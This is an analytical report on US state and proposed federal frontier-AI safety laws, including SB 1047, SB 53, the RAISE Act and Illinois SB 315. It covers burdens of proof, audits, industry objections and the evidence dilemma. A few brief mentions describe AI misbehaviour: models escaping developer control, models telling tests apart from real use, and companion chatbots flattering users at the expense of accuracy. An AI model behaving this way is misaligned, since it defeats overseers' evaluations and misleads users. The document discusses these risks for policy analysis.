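The September 2025 amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A large company might find a single penalty cheaper than delaying a release by a week, though several violations could bring several penalties. Bad publicity and lost customers could cost it more than the penalty.

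### Illinois adds an outside auditor

Illinois SB 315 starts with the same duties as California's SB 53 and adds an annual independent audit from 2028. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the September amendments removed that requirement.

Because Illinois copied California's approach, an auditor will mainly check a developer's conduct against the developer's own framework. The Attorney General would still ordinarily have to prove a violation in court, but an audit can make one easier to find. For example, an auditor who asks for test results can discover in a routine review that a developer skipped a safety test, which the state might otherwise learn only if an employee reported it or something went wrong.

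Auditors cannot settle open scientific questions, but they can confirm that a developer properly ran a test its own framework requires, even if the result is ambiguous. SB 1047 would have given auditors a wider task, because its duty of reasonable care did not depend on what the developer had chosen to promise. They would have had to assess compliance with that duty and identify any violations.

### Colorado's presumption in favour of careful developers

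Colorado's 2024 AI act covered algorithmic discrimination, such as a hiring program that unlawfully disadvantages older applicants, and not catastrophic risk. However, it used a rebuttable presumption that legislators could apply to frontier models. The act required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. If the Attorney General sued, the court would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had met the act's specific requirements, which included giving business customers information about a system's limitations and publishing a summary of how it managed the risks.

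The Attorney General could have overcome the presumption with evidence that the developer had been careless anyway, such as internal emails showing that engineers knew their program was rejecting qualified older applicants and left it unchanged. Without such evidence, the developer would have won.

A plaintiff normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption may have changed fewer verdicts than it seems. It was useful to companies mainly because they knew in advance which steps would put them in a strong position. The act also offered a separate defence to developers that found and corrected their own violations while following a recognised risk management framework, but they had to prove that they qualified for it.

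Colorado postponed the act until June 2026 and replaced it in May, before its duties took effect. The new law relies on companies notifying people affected by automated decisions. Repealing the old duty of care also removed the presumption attached to it. To enforce a notice requirement, a state mainly has to show that a company failed to give notice, which is usually simpler than showing that it designed its software carelessly.

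### Illinois SB 3444: publishing reports in exchange for immunity

Evidence of carelessness would have rebutted Colorado's presumption, but only intent or recklessness would have removed the immunity in Illinois SB 3444. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it.

The difference between negligence and recklessness is what the developer knew. A driver who fails to notice a red light is negligent, while a driver who sees it and drives through is reckless. Under SB 3444, victims of an AI-assisted attack would have had to prove that the developer consciously ignored the danger, not just that a sensible developer would have caught it.

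Not knowing about a danger would usually have helped the developer's case, since it is hard to consciously ignore an unknown risk. But a court could well have found a company reckless if its scientists had warned that a model might help terrorists and its managers had cancelled further tests to avoid finding out.

Anthropic (2026) rejected this kind of exchange in its policy proposals for Congress. Its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, says that complying with a federal safety regime should not by itself give a developer immunity or a presumption against liability under state law.

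### Laws that put the burden on government

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. If the state or a local government restricts that ability in a way that infringes rights to property or free expression, the restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Courts apply a similar test, *strict scrutiny*, to laws that restrict fundamental rights. Strict scrutiny is far more demanding than the rational-basis test, and the government has the burden of meeting it.

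The act still allows safety rules. For example, it requires a risk management policy for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, so a power company that puts AI in charge of part of the grid must write one. The act is also an ordinary statute, so a later Montana legislature could repeal it or make an exception for frontier models.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would also make the government prove its case, but only when it wants to block a model. *Politico* published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic circulated it in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's casualty or damage threshold. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping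 its developer's control.

"Imminent" is a stricter test than SB 53's "material". Suppose a model could help a group build a biological weapon over the next 18 months. The risk might be foreseeable and material today, but a judge could reasonably doubt that it was imminent until the group was much closer to finishing.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The omission may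 matter less than it appears, since a judge could block a model only after finding an imminent risk of mass harm.

No other federal agency or official could suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would also override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If so, the Commerce Department's case in federal court could be the only way to block a model on those grounds. After the criticism, Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would revise it.

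Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that limiting the government's shutdown power could make sense if lawmakers did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. CNA reports that the federal government used such power in June, forcing Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A heavy burden of proof would protect developers from arbitrary orders but also make justified orders harder to obtain.

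### A worked example: an inconclusive test for biological misuse

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model and wants to know whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. It gives 40 biology graduates a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Half use the model and half use only the internet. Nine of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with six of the 20 without it.

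With so few people, the difference could easily be luck. The 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 45, so the company has shown neither that the model is dangerous nor that it is safe.

Under the April 2024 draft of SB 1047, the company could not use this result to rule out a hazardous capability. It would have to keep its safety protocol, its protections against theft and its ability to shut the model down. It could still release the model with reasonable safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

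Under the final version of SB 1047, the company would have to take reasonable care whatever the test showed. If the Attorney General tried to stop the release, the inconclusive result alone would probably not prove an unreasonable risk. The Attorney General might do better to argue that the company was careless to test only 40 people when its competitors were testing 400. The bill made that comparison relevant, and the company's own records would show the size of its test.

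Under SB 53, the effect of an inconclusive test result would depend on the company's own framework. If the framework required extra safeguards only after tests showed that a model gave "significant help" with biological weapons, the company would not have to add them. If it required safeguards unless tests had ruled out significant help, the company would have to add them. The state would enforce either rule, so the company would in effect have decided for itself whether uncertainty required safeguards.

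The company would also have to summarize the result when it released the model. It could accurately report that the test was inconclusive. Claiming that the model "provides no meaningful help" would be risky, because the data do not support that claim and the company might struggle to show that it was reasonable to make it. If the claim violated the law, the state could win at most $1 million.

In Montana, officials who wanted to block the model would have to show that blocking it was demonstrably necessary. A test that could not distinguish a useful tool from a useless one would be poor evidence that blocking was necessary. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have the same difficulty proving an imminent risk, and the model would stay available.

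Some options in Anthropic's June framework could lead to a different result. One would let an agency seek remedies if an independent evaluator had too little time or access to evaluate a model properly. If outside evaluators had run the test and could recruit only 40 people because the company gave them three days with the model, the agency could ask for a ban on the company's future releases until the company corrected the problem. The agency would have to prove that the evaluation was inadequate, but not that the model was dangerous.

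## The industry case against the criteria

Trade associations have made most of the industry case against these laws, in letters and testimony to state officials between March 2024 and June 2026. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) represents businesses of every kind, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress represent technology companies. They argue that the laws use subjective words, that the harms are speculative, that no developer can guarantee how other people will use its model, and that size is a poor measure of danger. Legislators have conceded some of these points but not others.

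### The words are subjective

In their joint letter on SB 53, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet argued that the phrase "specific and substantial danger" in the bill's whistleblower section is subjective (reprinted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

The groups contrasted the criteria with existing whistleblower laws, which they said protect people who report something illegal. A court can determine whether a company broke a rule, but judgments about the size of a danger vary more from person to person. The groups added that researchers often try new things in unfamiliar settings and disagree about what is risky. One engineer might see a substantial danger in a test result that another considers routine. If the first engineer took the result to the Attorney General, the company could not be sure whether the law protected the disclosure. The groups wanted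 a "brightline threshold" instead.

They weakened the point by citing federal laws that they said already protect employees who report "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". The legislature kept the phrase in SB 53, and Illinois copied it.

Deadlines make unclear words harder to apply. The groups complained that a developer might not know all the facts within SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident. Illinois later set a shorter limit of 72 hours, which starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

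CCIA (2026) repeated the charge in March against Connecticut's SB 5, which also covered hiring software and AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or confidants). CCIA argued that companies would struggle to distinguish "imminent threats" from "more speculative risks" unless the bill defined "specific and substantial". It also objected that the bill would require companies to "immediately take action" against such a danger without specifying how certain they had to be before acting.

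NetChoice turned the complaint into a constitutional one. The Due Process Clause requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids and to set standards that prevent arbitrary enforcement. In testimony on the Connecticut bill, NetChoice (2026) called the terms "reasonably foreseeable" and "capable of" "paradigmatic examples of unconstitutional vagueness". The terms came from a section that barred companies from offering minors an AI companion if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion was capable of certain behaviour, such as flattering a user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy. NetChoice argued that a chatbot answering unpredictable users is capable of saying almost anything.

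NetChoice separately objected to the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, calling "foreseeable and material risk" a standard "untethered to any demonstrated probability of occurrence". Misuse of a powerful technology is always foreseeable, so on a broad reading almost any capable model would qualify. The objection applies equally to California, New York and Illinois, whose definitions open with the same words. But NetChoice gave little weight to the word "material" or to the casualty and damage thresholds, which exclude most kinds of misuse. Connecticut enacted SB 5 later in the spring.

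NetChoice (2026) told an Illinois House committee in May that SB 315 would ban the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". It asked whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe was reasonable, or a 0.01% chance. It also asked whether "meaningful human oversight" required a person to review every decision, review every tenth decision, or only monitor from a distance. NetChoice argued that if nobody can say where the line is, a company cannot know whether it has complied and an auditor cannot check.

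The question about percentages was aimed at a ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk, which SB 315 did not contain. The enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly has no such ban, and neither do the definitions and developer duties in the version the Senate passed five days before the testimony. NetChoice also criticised a child-safety provision that appears in neither. It may have had in mind the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate House bill that combined frontier rules with child protection. The question would have been fair for SB 1047 or the June 2025 RAISE Act, which both included such a ban.

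The phrase "meaningful human oversight" stayed in the Illinois law. But when NetChoice (2026) asked Governor Pritzker for a veto a week later, it no longer mentioned vague definitions. It told him that if he saw merit in the rest of the bill, he could strike out only the audit requirement.

### The harms are speculative

In a letter to California senators, Chamber of Progress (2024) argued that SB 1047 forced developers to write "speculative fiction" about "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". After the Assembly passed the bill that August, Todd O'Boyle, the group's senior technology policy director, accused legislators of "passing laws based on science fiction fantasies". His statement, in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*.

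The film references reflect an argument about priorities. Complying with a safety law takes money and engineers' time whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is imaginary, the public bears the expense and gets no protection. O'Boyle wanted legislators to pursue "real-life bad actors and harms" instead.

A coalition led by CalChamber used the word "speculative" more carefully in CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, an appeal to legislators before the August 2024 vote. The coalition questioned how a duty of "reasonable care" could work "in the context of speculative CBRN risks". It asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it could not totally rule out that someone would later use it to cause critical harm.

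Reasonable care depends partly on how likely the harm is. A shopkeeper has a fair idea of how often customers slip on a wet floor, but nobody has a comparable figure for chemical attacks planned with an AI model. The possible death toll is also so high that almost any precaution could look worthwhile afterwards. A duty of reasonable care could then become a duty to eliminate the risk. Courts do not normally interpret reasonable care that way, but a developer facing the first such case could not be sure what a jury would decide.

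Nine signatories raised the same theme in a letter to New York's legislative leaders about the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) dates the letter to 12 May 2025. The text, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, contrasts the bill's "speculative benefits" with harms to industry that are "all too real". The signatories wanted supporters to show that the benefits would outweigh compliance costs and lost innovation. This argument places the burden of justifying the law on the legislature and does not require anyone to prove that catastrophe is impossible.

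They also pointed to an exemption for EmpireAI, a research project involving the state's universities, and asked why any powerful models should be exempt if such models were inherently dangerous. The same objection applies to the amended act, which still exempts accredited colleges for academic research.

In its Connecticut testimony, CCIA noted that consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and product liability laws already apply to AI, and asked legislators to add rules only for clear gaps "where demonstrable harms are not yet addressed". Under this narrower test, a harm that has never happened would not normally justify a new law.

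These objections only partly succeeded against SB 1047. Newsom's veto ended the bill's duty of reasonable care, but he rejected the claim that there was "no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. All three states enacted a definition that still includes the weapons CalChamber's coalition called speculative.

One change to SB 53, made in September 2025, moved towards the critics' position by narrowing some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) is reportable under its own heading only if it leads to death or injury.

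### Developers cannot answer for strangers

In opposing the early version of SB 1047, Chamber of Progress argued that a developer can test its own model but not everything other people might later do with it. The group called the positive safety determination "effectively impossible" to achieve because a developer had to allow for other people's changes to the model "before the capabilities of a model are even truly knowable".

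CalChamber objected that developers would have to certify the determination under penalty of perjury, although the certainty this required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". It argued that the user who intended the harm should be liable.

A clean test result offers limited assurance. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get nerve-agent instructions from a model and all of them fail. If later attempts resemble the tests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A million attempts by the public could then produce up to about 3,000 successes. People may also try methods the testers never considered. The *Floor Alert* gives the example of someone who trains a model on weapons data that its original developer left out.

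Open-source models make the problem worse because anyone can download and alter them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned Newsom that SB 1047's requirements would be "perhaps impossible to comply with" for such models. It feared that start-ups would lose access to free models that help them compete with larger companies.

Both coalitions used vehicle analogies. CalChamber's coalition asked legislators to imagine an engine designer who had to guarantee that nobody would ever put the engine in a dangerous car, and who was automatically liable if somebody did. The New York signatories compared the RAISE Act to holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road. The signatories also objected to a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", meaning duties that apply before release and before anyone has been hurt, and argued that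 human ingenuity makes misuse too hard for developers to predict.

The engine analogy fits the first draft of SB 1047 better than the version legislators were about to vote on. By August 2024, the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The car analogy is also exaggerated, because the RAISE Act covered only very large harms. But both coalitions were right that those bills made developers responsible for some misuse by other people.

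Legislators have since conceded most of this argument. California dropped the safety determination before SB 1047 passed, and New York later removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wanted SB 53 to state that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party substantially modifies its model. The enacted law includes only a narrower exclusion for models combined with other software. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) raised the same issue in Illinois, saying SB 315 did not make clear who is liable when a downstream user changes a model.

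### Size is a poor stand-in for danger

The trade groups have attacked two measures of size. In 2024, CalChamber's coalition criticised SB 1047 for relying on a model's computing power and cost instead of what the model could do. The coalition called the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", arguing that it would cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. By 2025 the main target was SB 53's revenue threshold. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size".

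Their example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had capabilities similar to those of much larger developers. They also quoted the expert group that Newsom had set up after his veto. The group cautioned against generic thresholds based on the developer because these could miss small companies with risky models and catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

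Newsom had already accepted this argument when he vetoed SB 1047. His veto message said that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

Taken at face value, the groups were asking for stricter coverage. Under SB 53, a company with $40 million in annual revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, but it need not publish a safety framework. If the law went by the model's risk alone, this company could owe the same duties as Google. The change would also suit large companies, which now bear costs that their smaller competitors avoid.

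The legislature instead raised the revenue threshold. The committee lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, so some opponents presumably welcomed what these three groups disliked. All three states enacted the computing and revenue thresholds. According to the findings of another Illinois bill, models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need further legislation. California's Department of Technology can recommend definitions based on capability, but only the legislature can adopt them.

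The industry groups' demand that laws cover models according to risk is hard to reconcile with their demand for clear wording. A threshold of 10^26 operations is about as clear as a legislature can make it, while deciding which models are dangerous requires the kind of judgement that the groups call subjective. The Consumer Technology Association wanted Illinois to separate low-risk models from those that pose "reasonably foreseeable catastrophic risks", less than three months after NetChoice had called "reasonably foreseeable" unconstitutionally vague in Connecticut.

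CCIA's own positions are also in tension. It signed the New York letter, complaining that compliance costs fall hardest on "upstart" developers, and four months later co-signed the SB 53 letter, asking California not to overlook small ones. These positions can be consistent if the duties are light and apply only to risky models, but the groups did not propose a test for identifying those models.

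### The industry is divided

In its letter to the committee, Anthropic supported SB 53 and, unlike the trade groups, welcomed its focus on large companies and its exemptions for smaller ones, which Anthropic considered less likely to build powerful models. It preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued that although Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published safety policies of some kind, without a law they might face growing pressure to cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with rivals.

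OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois SB 315, including its provisions on audits. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that "clear expectations around safety, transparency, incident reporting, and accountability matter", according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple, Amazon and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked legislators to reject the bill. Chamber of Progress says its partners have no vote or veto over its positions, so its opposition does not establish that any of those companies opposed the bill. NetChoice has a similar disclaimer.

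Some lobbyists wanted Illinois to follow California and New York. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. A company that operates across the country may prefer one imperfect definition shared by all three states to a different definition in each.

By the time SB 315 reached Governor Pritzker, the dispute was mostly about audits. CCIA (2026) told him that no recognised standards, licences or oversight bodies existed for auditors of frontier AI. The Consumer Technology Association, 80% of whose members are small or early-stage companies, also warned of a shortage of qualified auditors. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, had signed the 2025 New York letter, which described annual audits as a barrier to new competitors.

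Most start-ups would never face an Illinois audit, because the requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that grows past that level has 90 days before the requirement begins, or until January 2028 if that is later. The concern about a shortage of auditors is more substantial, and legislators partly addressed it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, would have started audits in January 2027 and required only that they follow "best practices". The final law delayed audits by a year and added rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and access to confidential material.

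New York legislators dropped their audit requirement after months of negotiation, according to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The center considers the industry's objection weak and notes that Illinois auditors will check each company against its own standards. That makes the auditor's task easier than NetChoice suggested, because a company can write its framework in terms that an auditor can verify.

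CCIA asked Illinois to study the question first, as Virginia had decided to do. Virginia's study will consider the nature and size of AI risks, whether "measurable and objective metrics" exist for judging them, and whether the state could license independent organisations to do the checking. CCIA also named Connecticut as an example to follow, citing the enacted version of SB 5, the bill it had opposed in March.

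## The case for duties before harm has occurred

In asking Illinois to study the question first, CCIA assumes that good evidence will arrive before the harm does. Supporters of the laws doubt it. They argue that some of the harms would be permanent, that developers keep much of the evidence to themselves, and that competition may weaken voluntary safeguards while legislators wait. They add that acting early imposes little burden, because the laws mostly require what leading developers already say they do.

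### Harms that nobody can undo

Regulators usually learn from accidents. Cars crash every day, so a state can lower a speed limit, count the deaths and revise the limit if necessary. States could not learn about engineered pandemics this way, because the first one might kill millions.

The expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 accepted this reasoning. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned that powerful AI without safeguards could cause "potentially irreversible harms". They argued that evidence includes modelling, prediction and historical comparison as well as observed damage. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

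That example shows that a prediction can count as evidence, but predictions about AI have weaker support. Physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear weapons, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what an AI model will do. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature. They found that some experts thought large-scale harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months.

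A record without disasters does not prove that the risk is low either. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100 each year, ten years would still pass without one about 90% of the time. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore not be enough to reliably tell this hypothetical risk from a much smaller one.

The last chance to act can also come well before the harm, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. If a company published a dangerous model's weights in March and terrorists used them in November, a law passed in December could not retrieve the copies.

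### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so policymakers may act too early or too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", the phrase that California's committee staff borrowed from the 2025 edition.

The 2026 edition adds that early measures might be harmful as well as ineffective. For example, legislators might require a test that later models can pass without being safe, and companies might have to keep running it for years. Opponents of early regulation can therefore cite the dilemma as readily as supporters, and Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy.

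Evidence of danger can arrive late, partly because developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Lawmaking adds to the delay, since a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best models improve significantly from month to month. A legislature that began drafting only once the evidence was conclusive could be years late.

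Supporters say disclosure can reduce both risks. Companies will have done some unnecessary paperwork if the danger is imaginary, but the state may learn about it sooner if it is real. Bommasani and colleagues recommend several such policies, which they call "evidence-generating". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers agree on, also concludes that more reporting by frontier developers would greatly help research on the risks. The argument is much weaker for bans and licences, which would be expensive mistakes if the danger were imaginary.

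### Developers hold most of the evidence

A developer knows what data it used to train a model, what safety problems arose and how the model performed on private tests, but outsiders often know little of this. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. Independent scientists can rarely afford to build their own for comparison, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

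If a state imposed duties only after someone had publicly proved that frontier models were dangerous, every developer would have a reason to avoid testing for danger. A company that thoroughly tested its model for biological misuse and published a worrying result would help bring on regulation, whereas a rival that ran no tests would help prevent it.

Supporters in California drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that suppressing independent research had limited consumers' choices, undermined stronger state policies and led to expensive litigation. They drew a related lesson from energy companies, whose internal documents had described the risks of climate change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the tobacco comparison to explain why SB 53 makes developers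 publish a report with each new model.

Bommasani and colleagues added that they were not attributing the tobacco industry's motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency. Several have also published worrying test results about their own models. Researchers outside the tobacco industry could compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers, but outsiders have no such figures for AI catastrophes and depend more heavily on the companies' own tests. This difference strengthens the case for disclosure, even though the tobacco comparison is weak as an accusation against AI companies.

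SB 53 only partly removes the incentive for developers to stay silent about risks. A company that plans few tests in its framework will have few results to publish. The public will also see less than the state. Developers' summaries of the risks from internal use are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services' annual report will cover incidents only in anonymised, combined form. This secrecy can protect trade secrets and keep dangerous details from criminals, but it also prevents readers of the report from learning which company's model was involved in an incident.

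### Competition and voluntary promises

Developers can disclose their safety practices without a law, and many do. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Anthropic had warned the committee that competition could erode these practices, and it repeated that warning in its public endorsement of SB 53 (Anthropic, 2025).

Suppose two companies are about to release rival models and each needs six more weeks to finish its safety tests. If both wait, neither gains an advantage, but a company that waits alone may lose customers to the other. Each may skip the remaining tests for fear that the other will, even though both would prefer to finish them. A rule that requires both companies to finish testing before release removes that fear.

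Bengio and colleagues note that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so a company may spend less on preventing them than society would want. Customers may not correct this by themselves, because the people harmed may not be customers. For example, someone who dies in a chemical attack may never have used the model that helped the attacker.

SB 53 relieves only some of this pressure. A company must follow its framework but can still weaken it. The state also cannot control competition between countries. A government may hesitate to slow its own developers if other countries have no comparable rules, and opponents can make the same argument against a state law.

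Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument. It already publishes a safety framework and detailed reports on its models, so the law adds little to its costs, while a less open rival would have to start from scratch. But supporters who don't sell models have made the same argument. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, says the bill writes voluntary commitments into law to create a "level playing field".

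Critics may fairly ask what the law adds if developers already do most of what it requires. Supporters can answer that a company may abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. Existing practice is good evidence that large developers can afford to comply, but not that the duties are strong enough. In the same press release, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that AI companies had fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. However, SB 53 holds developers mainly to their own standards rather than to public ones like those health inspectors apply to sandwich shops.

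### Limits on the argument from irreversibility

The argument from irreversible harm could justify almost any rule, because someone can imagine a permanent disaster arising from nearly every technology, and no finite cost looks too high beside human extinction. Supporters limit the argument by relying on the laws' harm thresholds, the three routes to harm the laws list, and their focus on large developers.

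The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the three routes by *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools allow. A search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but the committee's staff argued that a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user through making a new pathogen. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended that policymakers centre their decisions on marginal risk, which excludes dangers that society already accepts from older technology.

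Supporters defend the revenue threshold partly on competition grounds. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company did not want to "stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

These limits select harms by their size and how they come about, regardless of whether they can be reversed. A $1 billion theft could meet the damage threshold even though the money can be returned, while forty deaths, which are permanent, fall short of the casualty threshold. The argument from irreversibility therefore better explains why the laws cover mass deaths than why they cover property losses.

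Fixed thresholds may also fit less well as the industry changes. In May 2026 Shaw Local quoted Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, who objected that with AI growing so fast, "$500 million in revenue is actually not that much money". The computing threshold, by contrast, may become too narrow, because it counts only the computing power used in training, and developers can now improve a model's performance by letting it use more while it answers.

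### Supporters disagree over whether disclosure is enough

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in a late 2025 memo that SB 53 was a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It wrote that a company could in effect publish a framework saying "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". Even a company that discovered a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

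The claim about empty frameworks may be slightly overstated. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a court could decide that a document with no commitments does not qualify. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection understood the bill to require only an explanation of "whether and how" developers do these things, so a company that promised one short questionnaire and a yearly meeting might well comply.

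ARI wanted any federal law to require outside verification and to let agencies set standards, change which developers the law covers and respond to emergencies. It also praised the original RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safeguards and banning unreasonably risky releases. To support outside verification, it quoted the California report, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" because tobacco companies had distorted public understanding even when evidence was available. The tobacco comparison had helped to justify the disclosure law, but on this reading it supports stronger rules.

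The political reply is that stronger standards have repeatedly failed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York withdrew its release ban, and SB 53 lost its audit requirement before it passed. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said in a statement published by Shaw Local that Illinois's SB 315 built on approaches that lawmakers believed were "politically achievable". But he worried that modest standards could become the long-term norm.

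Legislators settled for disclosure because requiring more was politically difficult, but that does not show that disclosure is enough. Political conditions can also change quickly. In May 2026, eight months after California dropped its audit requirement, the Illinois Senate passed a bill with one by 52 votes to 5.

Some supporters also prefer disclosure on its merits. Amodei told KQED that the precise tests in SB 1047 would have been too rigid and soon out of date. But he thought SB 53 could go further. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and safeguards, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules.

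The two camps also differ on how much evidence would justify a *substantive duty*, which requires developers to make a model safer as well as describe it. ARI considers the existing evidence enough to require reasonable safeguards. It cites developers' warnings about biological threats and their discoveries that attackers had used their models in cyberattacks. ARI sets a higher standard for emergency powers, requiring a catastrophic risk that is occurring or about to occur. Its memo does not define either standard as a probability or a test result.

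Bommasani and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence, which they called growing but inconclusive. They used it to argue for disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They also wrote that well-designed rules could address "scientifically validated or widely hypothesized harms", so they did not insist on an observed disaster. Anthropic was less concerned about the amount of evidence than about the danger of writing detailed tests into a statute.

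Developers have sometimes taken precautions without proof that a model was dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. SB 53 would require such safeguards only if the developer's own framework required them.

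## How regulators decide which harms warrant duties

Governor Newsom has changed his view of which duties the evidence supports. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, saying it lacked an empirical basis. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. By 2026 AI models had begun breaking into outside computer systems, and in November of that year his administration proposed letting the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Expert advice shaped both SB 53 and the proposal.

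### What Newsom's veto message asked for

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe. But he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53. He did not define "empirical trajectory analysis", but it probably means measuring how quickly models gain dangerous abilities and projecting the trend. Officials can do this before any disaster. For example, if successive models completed 5%, 20% and 45% of the steps in a simulated attack on a power grid, the trend would be evidence of danger.

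Newsom cited work of this kind as a model. The US AI Safety Institute was writing guidance on national security risks, and state agencies were studying how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure. He said the institute's guidance would guard against "demonstrable risks", which could mean harms that people have already suffered or harms that tests show could happen. The second reading fits better with his refusal to wait for a catastrophe.

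Newsom also objected to how SB 1047 chose which models to regulate. He said its criteria did not include whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. On this view, a small model that controls a water plant may need more regulation than a large one that writes restaurant menus.

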